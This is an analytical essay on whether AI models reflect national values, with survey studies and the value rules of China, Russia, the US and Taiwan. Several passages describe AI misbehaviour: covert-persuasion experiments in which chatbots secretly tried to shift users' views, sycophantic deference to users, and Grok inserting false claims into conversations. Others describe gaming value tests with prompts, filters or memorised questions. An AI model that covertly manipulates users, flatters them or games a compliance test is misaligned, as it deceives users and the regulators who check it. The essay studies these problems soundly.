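Sahabat-AI chose the most popular response in 68.6 percent of 1,834 dilemmas, compared with 67.5 percent for Gemma 2, a difference of about 20 dilemmas. The training moved the model slightly in the intended direction. GPT-5.4 and a newer, larger Gemma model, neither adapted to Indonesia, both reached about 73 percent.

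The researchers also told the models to answer as citizens guided by Pancasila, Indonesia's five official state principles, which include belief in God and national unity. With this instruction, most models agreed slightly less often with actual Indonesians. The researchers suspect that the models don't understand Pancasila well. Another possible explanation is that Indonesians, like the Indian fathers who oppose a marriage across caste lines, don't always follow their country's public commitments in daily life.

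The evidence on Arabic models is thinner and mixed. Jais was clearly distinctive in its descriptions of politicians. But *Which India Survives Translation?* cites an audit in which all 16 models, including some trained only on Arabic, tended to choose Western names and things over Arab ones, even when the prompt had an explicitly Arab setting. The audit tested associations, and a model that favors Western names might still give advice that most Emiratis would accept. International models seem to leave a gap for Gulf developers to fill. When *CCD-Bench* (2025) offered 17 popular models a choice between answers typical of different world regions, they chose the Middle Eastern and North African answer only 5.8 percent of the time.

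Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) provide the best evidence for Europe in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*. They asked ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral questions from the European Social Survey and compared the answers with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries. On each question, a model lost points in proportion to the distance between its answer and the person's.

The models' answers matched those of Swedes best and Bulgarians worst. Within countries, they were closer to the answers of people with more education and money, and they matched Muslims less well than any other demographic group. The pattern was similar across all ten models, so Mistral's French origin doesn't appear to have given its models a distinctly French or even European outlook. A Bulgarian who switched from ChatGPT to Mistral would probably still get answers closer to a Swede's than to her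 own.

The overall scores are harder to interpret because the two models with the highest average match with Europeans, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, both tended to choose the middle of the scale. A model that always chooses the middle is never very far from anyone's answer, so it may score better than a model with firm views that half the population shares.

### Whether survey answers predict advice

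A woman might describe her marriage to a chatbot and ask what she should do, but people rarely ask one to rate how justifiable divorce is from 1 to 10, as a survey does. A model's survey score matters to her only if models that rate divorce as justifiable give different advice from those that don't.

National models may not express their nation's values. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* cites a study by Kharchenko and colleagues, who asked models for advice on behalf of people from many countries. The models could tell opposing cultural values apart but didn't apply them consistently in their advice, even when the prompt named the user's country.

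A model's answers to the same question can also vary. Wightman and colleagues asked each question 20 times. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer every time on 77 percent of the questions, and DeepSeek V4 on 15 percent. They used each model's most common answer, which is reasonable for a survey, but a user who asks once may get a different one.

Models also tend to refuse the questions on which national values differ most. Wightman and colleagues left out eight questions that at least one model never answered, most of them about controversial topics or particular institutions. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* excluded a quarter of the models from its main World Values Survey comparison because they refused questions on subjects such as abortion. Users who ask about abortion in conversation may well get answers, which these studies don't measure.

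Removing the answer options changes the results too. When Supryadi and colleagues let the models respond to the Indonesian dilemmas in their own words, most of the leading models recommended cooperation in more than three-quarters of cases, usually a solution that would satisfy everyone. The Indonesian respondents were much more willing to insist on a rule, give way or avoid the conflict. Sahabat-AI was closer to them than the large international models were, a difference that had barely shown in its multiple-choice score. But part of the contrast between the models and the people may come from the format, because the models could write anything while the people had to choose from four options.

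The Indian father who wants to stop his daughter's wedding would probably get this cooperative kind of answer from many models. They might advise him to listen to her, meet the young man and look for common ground. That advice favors the marriage without any claim that caste is wrong, and a questionnaire about caste wouldn't reveal this tendency.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) points out that the questionnaires were designed to capture how people think. A person's answers about loyalty are usually consistent with each other, and psychologists rely on this when they infer a general value from a few statements. A model's answers may lack that consistency. A model may also have been trained on the questions and published results of the World Values Survey, as Wightman and colleagues warn, and could then reproduce a country's known answers from memory.

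A better test would be to collect real requests for advice from people in a country, have several models reply, and ask other residents to judge the replies without knowing which model wrote them. Chae and colleagues did something similar for customs, with 15 raters, but none of these studies did it for moral advice.

### What a national average means

Researchers usually compare a model's values with the national average, which may be a poor benchmark even if the model's values are measured perfectly. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* reports that, on the moral foundations questions, the average Chinese ratings were slightly more similar to the answers of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people.

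A country's average answers can be closer to the answers of individual foreigners than to those of its own citizens if its citizens disagree more than the foreigners do. Suppose half of a population answers (1, 0, −1) and the other half (1, −1, 0). Their average is (1, −0.5, −0.5), which has a similarity of about 0.87 with each person's answers. If everyone in a second country answers (1, −0.5, −0.5), the first country's average matches them perfectly, although nobody in the first country gave those answers. The real data are messier, but a model trained to match the Chinese average on this questionnaire might likewise seem more familiar to Americans than to many Chinese users.

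The researchers found that each of the 20 models favored Americans by a much larger margin than the Chinese average did, so the anomaly doesn't account for the main finding.

Indonesians disagreed even more. On average, 61.6 percent of the five respondents to each dilemma chose the most popular answer, compared with about 50 percent if they had chosen at random among the four options. If the four options were about equally popular overall, the study's agreement statistic implies that two Indonesians made the same choice only about 40 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with the average respondent 52 percent of the time. The best of the models may therefore agree with Indonesians more often than Indonesians agree with one another, although Supryadi and colleagues describe the models as substantially misaligned with Indonesian preferences.

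Nationality still matters to how closely a model matches a person. In the European data, the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, larger than the gap between any two groups defined by religion, income or another single characteristic. A person's country alone predicted how closely a model matched them about as well as 15 demographic characteristics combined. The differences between countries hardly shrank when the researchers adjusted for some countries having more graduates or churchgoers than others.

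The effect of country depends on which values are measured. The figures above come from questions that included political and social issues. When Wightman and colleagues used only the 21 questions about personal values, such as how much someone identifies with a person who cares about tradition, country explained much less for most models. "National values" may therefore refer mainly to the opinions that a country's politics and media produce. These opinions can change within a few years, as opinion on same-sex marriage did in many countries, so a model trained to match them could soon be out of date.

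The surveys date quickly. The latest World Values Survey wave used in these studies began in 2017, and some of its interviews took place during the Covid-19 pandemic. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) treats old data and unrepresentative samples as problems for the whole field. Comparisons between countries are also uncertain, because a question can mean different things in different places. Wightman and colleagues cite research by Alemán and Woods, who found that the World Values Survey's value scales allow meaningful comparison only among rich, long-industrialized democracies. If they are right, a score that compares a model with both Americans and Chinese is questionable regardless of how the model answers. The 19 items about particular actions may be less affected, since "divorce" is easier to translate than a general attitude.

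### How current the evidence is

Many of the models in these studies are now old, as the table shows.

| Study | Newest models tested | National or regional models from elsewhere | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | GPT-4o, Qwen2 | HyperClovaX, Exaone, Mistral, Typhoon, Nordic-Llama3 | Native speakers' ratings |
| Buyl and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen 2.5 | Jais, Silma, Mistral, Teuken and several Russian models | None |
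| *Made-in China, Thinking in America* | Claude Opus 4, Kimi K2 | None | Survey respondents |
| Luther and Brown | GPT-5, DeepSeek V3.1 | Mistral Large | Published country scores |
| *Inspect India Evals* | Gemma 2, DeepSeek-R1 14B | Sarvam-M | None |
| Supryadi and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Sahabat-AI, SEA-LION | Five Indonesians per dilemma |
| Wightman and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 | Mistral Medium 3.5 | Survey respondents |

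Developers have since replaced even the newest of these models. The knowledge scores are probably the most outdated, since the gaps of 16 and 27 points between GPT-4o, HyperClovaX and Typhoon may be much larger or smaller in their successors. The tilt towards rich Western populations seems more durable, because Wightman and colleagues used a different survey and found it again in models from 2026.

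None of the studies in the table tested the flagship models of the main national programs, including Sarvam-105B, Jais 2 and K2 Think V2, so they can't show whether those models' moral judgements resemble those of Indians or Emiratis. The only Indian model tested, Sarvam-M, is a retrained Mistral model that Sarvam has since superseded.

South Korea is better equipped than most countries to test whether its national models express its values. According to *LKValues* (2026), researchers there have used large national surveys to build KorNAT, which tests whether a model shares Korean social values. The government could add KorNAT to its own model competition, whose benchmark does not test moral judgement.

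Cost probably doesn't explain why such tests are rare. Supryadi and colleagues paid each of their 185 Indonesian respondents 15 yuan, about $2, so all the human answers behind their benchmark cost less than $400.

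## Values that governments require by law

Building a model domestically does little to ensure that its answers reflect the nation's moral judgements. A government that wants particular answers can also impose a value requirement, which is a legal or contractual condition that a model's answers conform to values the state has named. The government can apply this requirement to models it did not help build, and writing a rule costs much less than training a model.

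These requirements differ most in what a developer loses by failing to meet them. In China, the developer can't offer its chatbot to the public. In the United States, it loses government contracts but can sell the same model to everyone else. In Russia, from March 2027, it will not get a protected status that brings state support and perhaps the exclusive right to supply some state systems. Taiwan places no such duty on developers, though it has strong reasons to dislike the values in Chinese chatbots, and it has funded its own model.

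### China: a condition of entering the market

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect that August. Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold "core socialist values". The Communist Party has promoted twelve of these values since 2012: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship. Most people in most countries would endorse nearly all of them. Article 4 also bans output such as content that incites subversion of state power, harms the country's image or undermines national unity.

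The measures cover services for the public in mainland China and exempt models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public. Providers of services that could influence public opinion, which in practice include all general chatbots, must pass a security assessment and register with the regulator.

In February 2024 China's national cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document, TC260-003, that set numerical thresholds for meeting the duty. The developer must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training text by hand and find at least 96 percent acceptable. It must also write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks and put at least 1,000 of them to the model, which must answer at least 90 percent acceptably. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions that it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of another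 set that it should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history and culture, which prevents a chatbot from passing by refusing to talk about China at all.

Eight of the 31 risks are classed as violations of core socialist values. They include subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity and false information. None concerns a lack of friendship, integrity or dedication, which are among those values. The tests mostly check for content that the state already forbids people to publish, rather than for the moral outlook that the requirement's name suggests.

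Officials test models themselves as well as using the developers' own results. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that the regulator's staff were putting batches of questions to models from companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba. A national standard that also uses question banks and pass rates, GB/T 45654-2025, came into force on 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but a company that ignored it would be unlikely to succeed in registering. The duty still comes from the 2023 measures, which the government labelled interim more than three years ago.

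#### Effects on political answers

For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused 36 percent of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3 percent. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter and less accurate answers. One described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist.

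The Chinese models also refused more often in English, even though their English training text probably included plenty of uncensored material. This suggests that developers taught the models to avoid these subjects and that censored web pages are only part of the cause. The comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the 2023 measures, because Chinese internet companies had already been censoring political content for two decades. A cleaner test would compare versions of one model from before and after its developer prepared it for registration.

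China has the strictest value requirement of any major country. It has produced chatbots that protect the Communist Party, but its effect appears to be largely confined to politics. Although the Chinese models that Buyl and colleagues tested were harsh on dissidents, those tested in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, published about two years after the requirement took effect, still answered moral questions more like Americans than like Chinese people.

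The requirement also affects the many people outside China who use Chinese open-weight models, although they can undo some of its effects. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained on about 300 topics censored in China, and reported that the new version answered questions about them freely. Developers who adapt a Chinese model for other purposes may never test it on those topics.

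### Russia: a condition of protected status

Russia's law No. 243-FZ acts mainly as an incentive to developers, according to *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Denuo. It replaced a much broader draft that had gone through public consultation in the spring. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed the new bill in all three readings within two days, according to the technology news site CNews. President Vladimir Putin signed it on 26 July 2026. The law took effect on 1 September, but its provisions on model status start on 1 March 2027.

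#### Which models the law covers

*Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (Interfax, 2026) reports that the law applies to "large foundation models", which must have at least one billion parameters. They must also be general enough to perform many different tasks and serve as a basis for other software. *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) calls the parameter count a relatively crude threshold. The European Union instead looks mainly at the amount of computing used in training. It treats 10²³ operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose and presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk.

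A model with one billion parameters can run on a phone, while one version of GigaChat, from the state-controlled bank Sber, has 702 billion. But crossing the one-billion-parameter threshold has few consequences in itself. According to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), the specific security and documentation duties apply only to developers of models with "sovereign" or "national" status. The law may also cover foreign developers who serve Russian users, but its ownership rules prevent them from obtaining either status.

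#### Sovereign and national status

For either status, the Russian state or a Russian citizen without a second nationality must control more than half the votes in the developer. The model's answers must come from data centers in Russia that a Russian entity owns. The government must also have confirmed that the model complies with Russian legislation and with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

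A sovereign model needs a Russian developer at every stage, and that developer must be able to reproduce the whole process, including training. A national model may contain foreign components with open-source licenses, as long as a Russian company determines its essential characteristics. South Korea eliminated Naver from its competition for using a vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen, but Naver might have qualified under a rule like the one for national models.

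Russia has good reason to allow foreign components, because several of its leading models depend on Qwen. Kuteynikov and Popovets report that Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro with Qwen's parameters, and that T-Bank and the telecoms group MTS also built their models on Qwen. Sber trains GigaChat from scratch, but its engineers say they modeled the architecture on DeepSeek's. Copying a model's parameters can transfer its values, unlike copying its architecture, which only determines how the parameters fit together. A model officially approved for its Russian values could therefore retain behavior that Alibaba trained into Qwen for Chinese regulators, such as avoiding questions about Tiananmen Square, unless the Russian developer removed it.

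#### What status is worth

Russia will give developers of sovereign and national models priority for state support, according to the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026) reports that they will also get access to state data for training. They may train on copyrighted works without permission if they obtained a copy lawfully or the work is freely available for analysis. This exemption could save companies a lot of money they would otherwise have to pay publishers.

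The government may also require state information systems and other sensitive sectors to use only models with one of the two statuses. According to Parlamentskaya Gazeta, the parliament's newspaper, the government decides where to impose this requirement and can include critical infrastructure. Existing systems are exempt until September 2032 if they process and store their data in Russia. If the government uses this power widely, a developer whose model fails the values test will also lose its state customers.

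The business broadcaster BFM reported in August that taking the test would be voluntary. A startup selling games to teenagers could probably ignore it. But Kuteynikov and Popovets point out that the country's main developers, Sber, T-Bank, Yandex and MTS, all depend on state licenses, contracts and goodwill. That dependence makes it hard for them to turn down an official mark of loyalty.

#### The test and its draft rules

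Putin signed a decree in November 2022 that lists the traditional values. They include life, dignity, human rights and freedoms, patriotism, service to the Fatherland, a strong family, mercy, justice, collectivism, historical memory and the priority of the spiritual over the material. Under the plan, officials and the AI industry would together turn this list into a benchmark.

The arrangements for running the tests have changed. CNews, citing the newspaper *Vedomosti*, reported in August 2026 that officials and companies had agreed to let independent laboratories conduct them, so that no single organization would have control. The Ministry of Digital Development was drafting the rules with the FSB, the domestic security service, and the agency for technical security and export control. Under the plan, laboratories would also try to get around each model's safeguards, and the ministry would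 make the final decision.

On 30 November TV Rain, an independent Russian channel, reported that the ministry's draft decree gives the work to a single body, the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, at federal expense. Companies would disclose their model's architecture and number of parameters, confirm that their servers are in Russia and give the institute unlimited access to the model through its programming interface. The institute would use set tasks and reference data to score the model's answers, partly with the help of other AI models. It would update and publish the tasks no more than once a year.

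The government hasn't adopted these rules. According to CNews, the ministry has put them out for public discussion as part of a package, with a proposed start date of 1 March 2027.

Putin explained the purpose at a conference on 26 November, arguing that a model trained on foreign values imperceptibly passes them on to millions of people and shapes their minds, according to the state broadcaster Vesti. The newspaper Kommersant quotes him as saying that this concerns the sovereignty of "our thinking". By his argument, YandexGPT should also be a concern, but the law he signed lets a Russian model start from the Chinese model Qwen.

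### The United States: a condition of federal contracts

President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on 23 July 2025. It applies to large language models that federal agencies buy. Under its first principle, models should be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete. Under the second, they should be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and shouldn't manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas". A developer may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

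The order expressly does not regulate the private market. Unlike in China, a company that refuses to comply can still sell to the public. But developers usually sell versions of the same model to everyone, and some may adjust that model rather than maintain a separate one for the government. The order could therefore influence the answers ordinary Americans get, though it is easier to comply by writing a different system prompt for federal customers.

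A democracy can reasonably want its civil servants' tools to be neutral. A tax official shouldn't get different answers depending on whether a taxpayer seems to be a Democrat. But the order's only example of a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and it gives none from the political right. Its account of DEI includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Social scientists study both, and some of their findings are well supported. If an official asks whether employers discriminate by race, a model that reports the evidence satisfies the first principle but may seem to violate the second.

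In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, issued guidance that gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to revise their procurement policies and told them to make compliance a condition of new contracts. Vendors mainly have to supply documents, such as an acceptable use policy and a summary of how they trained and tested the model, and give users a way to report biased answers. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, the government's central buying agency, proposed a standard contract clause that included the neutrality principle.

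Unlike the Chinese standard, the guidance sets no pass mark. A vendor could measure neutrality with the method in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), which compares a model's replies to paired requests from opposite sides, such as requests for essays defending a Democratic policy and its Republican alternative. A model scores well if it answers both with equal effort and quality. This shows whether the model treats the two parties alike, but many political questions have more than two sides, and on some questions one side has the facts wrong.

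### Taiwan: a model without a requirement

Taiwan funded TAIDE in the hope of getting a chatbot better aligned with Taiwanese "culture and facts", as Chavez puts it. It did not copy China's methods by making every chatbot pass a test of democratic values. Nobody has to use TAIDE, and other developers don't have to match its answers.

In early 2025 Taiwan banned government agencies from using DeepSeek, but it cited information security as the reason. The ban doesn't cover private use, so a student at home can still ask DeepSeek whether Taiwan is a country.

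This approach respects the user's choice, but it protects only the people who choose TAIDE. The project's budget is too small for it to match the quality of ChatGPT or Qwen, and a student who prefers one of those chatbots gets its developer's values. The approach also leaves unintentional errors in other Taiwanese models uncorrected, such as the wrong date for National Day. A legal requirement might have caught that error before release, but an ordinary test of factual knowledge would have too, and such a test needs no official list of values.

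| | What failure costs a developer | Who judges | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | The right to offer a chatbot to the public | The developer first, then the internet regulator | Duty in force since August 2023; testing standard since November 2025 |
| Russia | State support, legal privileges and possibly state customers | The Ivannikov Institute, under the draft rules | Law in force; status provisions start in March 2027; test rules still in draft |
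| United States | Federal contracts | The agency that buys the model | Order signed in July 2025; agencies had until March 2026 to revise procurement policies |
| Taiwan | Nothing, as there is no requirement | Nobody | State-funded alternative, TAIDE |

### What a pass mark can show

A pass shows that one version of a model gave answers acceptable to the graders on most of the questions they asked. A single overall score can hide a complete failure on one subject. The Chinese document requires at least 50 questions on each of the most serious risks. In a bank of 2,000 questions, 50 is 2.5 percent, so a model that got all 50 wrong and everything else right would score about 97.5 percent, above the pass mark of 90.

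Chance also affects whether a model near the limit passes. A model that answers 89 percent of the whole bank acceptably has about a one-in-six chance of reaching 90 percent on a random sample of 1,000 questions. A developer who drew five separate samples and reported the best would pass about 60 percent of the time. Asking each question more than once would also affect the result, because a model's answer to the same question can vary, as Wightman and colleagues found.

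Russia's plan to publish its tasks would let citizens see what the state is asking, an advantage over a secret test. But developers could train on the published questions for at least a year before new ones replaced them. Liu and colleagues found that training on example answers shifts a model much less on questions the examples don't cover. A model could therefore score very well on the published tasks and remain almost unchanged on everything else. Examiners usually deal with this problem by publishing some questions and withholding others.

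A developer could also pass without retraining the model. The Ivannikov Institute would question models through a programming interface, where a system prompt or an output filter can supply the approved answers. If the developer released the model's parameters, anyone who ran them without that prompt or filter would get the original answers. Under the August plan, laboratories would have examined filtering and tried to bypass safeguards, which would have detected some of these workarounds.

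Christian and colleagues found that reward models, which score answers as AI graders do, keep some of the values of the models they were built on. If the Russian institute built its grader on the Chinese model Qwen, Qwen's values would influence which answers count as traditionally Russian. The institute could limit this influence by checking the grader against human scores, but it would then have to choose whose scores to use.

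None of these technical improvements would settle which answers are right. A columnist for the regional news site Pskovskaya Lenta Novostei asked how many points a model would get for patriotism, and what a wrong answer about historical memory would look like. The values on the list can also conflict. Suppose a mother asks whether her son should try to avoid being sent to the front. Life, mercy and a strong family, all listed in the decree, favor keeping him at home, while patriotism and service to the Fatherland, also listed, favor sending him. The decree doesn't rank these values, so the institute's staff would have to rank them when writing the reference answer, and their ranking would influence the model's advice more than the list itself.

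### A people's values or a government's

Giving a test to the public can show whose values it measures. If most Russians would fail the Russian test when answering in private, it can't be measuring values they hold. But a low public score doesn't always discredit a test. India's IT ministry rewarded models for avoiding caste stereotypes, and many Indians would probably do badly on those questions. The ministry can reply that equality is a public commitment in India's constitution, which binds the ministry too.

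A high public score doesn't prove that the requirement expresses Russians' values either. Russia bans "propaganda" of homosexuality to people of any age, and in 2023 its Supreme Court declared the "international LGBT movement" extremist. A reassuring answer to a young man who asks whether something is wrong with him because he is attracted to men would therefore probably fail the half of the test that covers legislation. Many Russians disapprove of homosexuality, so the state and the public may well agree on this question. That could be a coincidence or the result of years of state television. The requirement would express Russians' values only if the approved answer would change once they changed their minds, and nothing in the draft rules provides for that.

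It also matters whether a model can use the listed values to criticize the government. The rule of law is one of China's core socialist values, and human rights are on Russia's list. A Chinese user might ask whether imprisoning a human rights lawyer fit the rule of law, or a Russian might ask whether banning a protest respected human rights. If the values belong to the people, a model should sometimes be able to answer no and still pass. China bans output that incites subversion or harms the country's image, so that answer is dangerous for a developer. In Russia, which prosecutes people for "discrediting" the army, whether a model could pass with that answer depends on reference answers that the institute has yet to write.

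The American order does better by the same standard, although its choice of example is partisan. A federal employee's chatbot is allowed to present the case against the president's policies, including this order, and its vendor could argue that neutrality requires this. Voters can elect a president who revokes the order, and journalists and courts can challenge it in the meantime. While the order stands, one president's view of what counts as dogma applies to the models that federal agencies buy, including those used by employees who voted against him.

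## Whether a nation is entitled to set the values of the AI its people use

China and Russia have passed rules naming the values that AI models must respect, but passing a rule doesn't show that a state is entitled to make it. The usual justification is self-determination, the idea that a people should run its own affairs. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. Widely used AI assistants shape a people's beliefs and norms.
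2. A people has a claim to govern what shapes its common culture.
3. Foreign companies now do much of this shaping, and they answer to no one the people elects.
4. The state is the people's proper agent.

The conclusion is that the state may set the values of the AI its people use at home.

Each premise is true only with qualifications. The qualified argument gives a government much stronger support for offering its people a national model than for denying them any alternative.

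### How much assistants change people's minds

The best reason to doubt that assistants have much influence comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot that resembled ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, they told some users' chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Eight weeks of this moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). In a comparison group, a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued its case moved them by 0.36, about ten times as far. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points and the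 covert campaign by 1 point, which is too little to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size.

The covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. More chances to persuade might not have helped, because users whose habits led to over twice as many persuasive conversations were no more persuaded. On average, the chatbot's users rated it slightly more biased than the comparison group did and were less willing to recommend it.

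These results are reassuring about the risk of a company secretly swinging an election, but less so about moral advice, because people bring their moral problems to a chatbot themselves. The Indian father who asks whether to stop his daughter's wedding gives the chatbot an opportunity to influence him, and the whole conversation is about that decision. His case is closer to the open conversation, although an ordinary assistant has no instructions to change his mind.

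*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could change people's moral judgements. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change their ratings. When it argued for a stricter judgement, the average rating on a nine-point scale rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and two weeks later it was 4.7. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and then to 7.0. However, extreme ratings tend to move toward the middle when people answer a second time, which would also raise low ratings and lower high ones. Teng and colleagues report that this tendency doesn't explain their results, but with so few participants the size of the effect is very uncertain.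 *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), an experiment with 124 people, some of whom discussed 20 moral dilemmas with a model, also suggests that models can change people's moral judgements.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36 to 42 percent of the persuasive effect of a political conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. Such conversations can also change people's behavior, according to *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026).

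AI assistants may change a culture's norms without persuading anyone. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write awkward emails to a supervisor, such as a refusal. Without help, the Japanese participants apologized and softened their requests more than the Americans did. Blunt AI drafts made the Japanese participants' emails blunter, and apologetic drafts made the Americans' emails more apologetic. The change was larger when the draft clashed with the writer's own culture. The researchers chose strongly contrasting drafts and measured only the emails people sent, so the study doesn't show whether anyone's habits changed. They also found that models write more indirectly when prompted in Japanese, so ordinary assistants already adapt to some extent.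 Still, if millions of Japanese employees send slightly blunter emails every day, the norm may shift.

So assistants influence people who ask them about a subject or let them do the writing. That gives a nation's people a reason to care how assistants behave, but it doesn't show that any nation's values are in danger.

### Who governs a culture

*National Self-Determination* (Margalit and Raz, 1990) makes the best-known case for letting peoples govern what shapes their culture. It starts from "encompassing groups", whose cultures cover many areas of life, from work to family relations. People who grow up in such a group absorb its tastes and expectations, and they belong without having to achieve anything. The goals a person can pursue depend on the surrounding culture, and a person's self-respect depends partly on how others treat the group. Members therefore have a strong interest in the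 group's prosperity and are usually the best judges of whether it needs to govern itself.

The political philosopher Will Kymlicka makes a related argument, that a culture supplies the options people choose among and gives those options their meaning. An Indian bride who decides to live with her husband's parents is choosing something that her culture has made respectable. In another country, the same decision might look like a failure to grow up. David Miller, in *The Coherence of Liberal Nationalism*, describes two further arguments, that a shared national identity creates the trust democracy needs and the solidarity the welfare state needs. An assistant that half a country consulted about weddings and jobs would become part of that shared culture.

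Two critics object that such arguments treat cultures as more unified than they are. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that people need cultural materials, but that these needn't all come from one culture. A woman in Chennai can read Russian novels, follow English football and cook her grandmother's recipes without feeling that her life lacks a framework. The political theorist Seyla Benhabib argues that a culture looks like a coherent whole mainly to outsiders, or to insiders who want to control it. Most members experience it as a set of stories that people tell in different ways and argue over. Indians have long argued about caste, for instance, so an official who trains a model to give "the Indian view" of caste takes a side in that argument.

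Defenders of national self-determination can accept much of this. Miller writes that people are always renegotiating national identities, that everyone should be able to take part on an equal footing, and that there should be "no privileged guardians of national identity". Kymlicka distinguishes a culture's existence from its character at a particular time. His example is Quebec, where people gave up much of their Catholic way of life in the 1960s and remained Québécois.

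The surviving claim is that changes to a culture should come from its own members, through arguing and living differently, rather than from a few engineers abroad. This gives little support to an official list of values, because a ministry that writes one and trains a model to follow it becomes the kind of guardian that Miller rules out.

Margalit and Raz add that a group must exercise its right to self-determination for the sake of its own prosperity and self-respect, a condition many AI programs would fail. They say the Congolese province of Katanga couldn't claim self-determination just to keep control of its uranium mines. Much of the AI spending in India, France and the UAE is for industry, security or influence abroad, so this right doesn't justify it. Governments may not need that justification, since they can support an industry on ordinary economic grounds, but they can't then cite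 the nation's culture as a reason to control the output of the industry's models.

### Companies that nobody elected

Margalit and Raz expressly leave aside complaints about the power of multinational companies. The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination covers them. On that account, one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices as it pleases and the other has no control over that power, even if the power is never used. A slave with a kind master may do mostly what he likes, but he is still unfree because the master could change his mind at any time.

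OpenAI may use its power over users well, since its published rules limit what it will do for governments. But it can revise those rules, and users in Kenya have no vote on the changes. A chatbot's behavior can also change without warning. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball and sinus treatments. South Africans had no control over xAI, the American company responsible for Grok.

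An elected government has some power over the foreign AI companies its people use. India's parliament can regulate ChatGPT in India, just as it regulates imported food. Countries with large markets have the most leverage, so Estonia has much less over OpenAI than India does. Neither country could stop the US government from cutting off access, as it did with Anthropic's advanced models.

A more serious objection is that users can leave. Unlike a slave, who can't choose another master, someone who dislikes ChatGPT can switch to Claude or DeepSeek in a minute. They can also stay and tell ChatGPT to treat care of parents as a duty. If people can escape a power with almost no effort, calling it domination seems an overstatement.

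The strength of this objection depends on how much the alternatives differ. *POW* (2025) mapped the political positions that models from different companies were willing to express. Some companies' models covered a wider range than others, but most seemed unable or unwilling to express authoritarian left-wing or liberal right-wing views. In their comparison with Europeans, Wightman and colleagues also found that all the models they tested had much the same leanings, so a dissatisfied Bulgarian would have little reason to switch.

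Customization has limits too. Liu and colleagues found that an instruction hardly changes a model's opinions when training has pushed it firmly the other way. Users also have to notice a default before they can change it, and few would think to ask, for example, for a more apologetic email.

An assistant that agrees with its user creates a different problem. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that current training methods already produce models that defer to whoever is talking to them, which can keep that person from seeing that other views exist. If the father sets his assistant to share his opinion of caste, he gets what he wants, but he may never hear the case for his daughter and would then no longer be taking part in the national argument about caste.

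If the problem is too few real alternatives, a government can help by adding one. A national model that differed from the rest would make its users less dependent on any single company, including the one that built it, while removing the foreign assistants would make them more dependent. It would not help much if the remaining company were domestic, since Sarvam's users have no more control over its unpublished specification than over OpenAI's published one.

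### Whether the state acts for its people

Most of the UAE's residents are not citizens, and even citizens can't vote the government out of office. By Pettit's test, a government that its people can't control dominates them, and giving it authority over their AI assistants would extend that domination. OpenAI can give an Emirati dissident a bad answer, but it doesn't have the government's power to arrest her.

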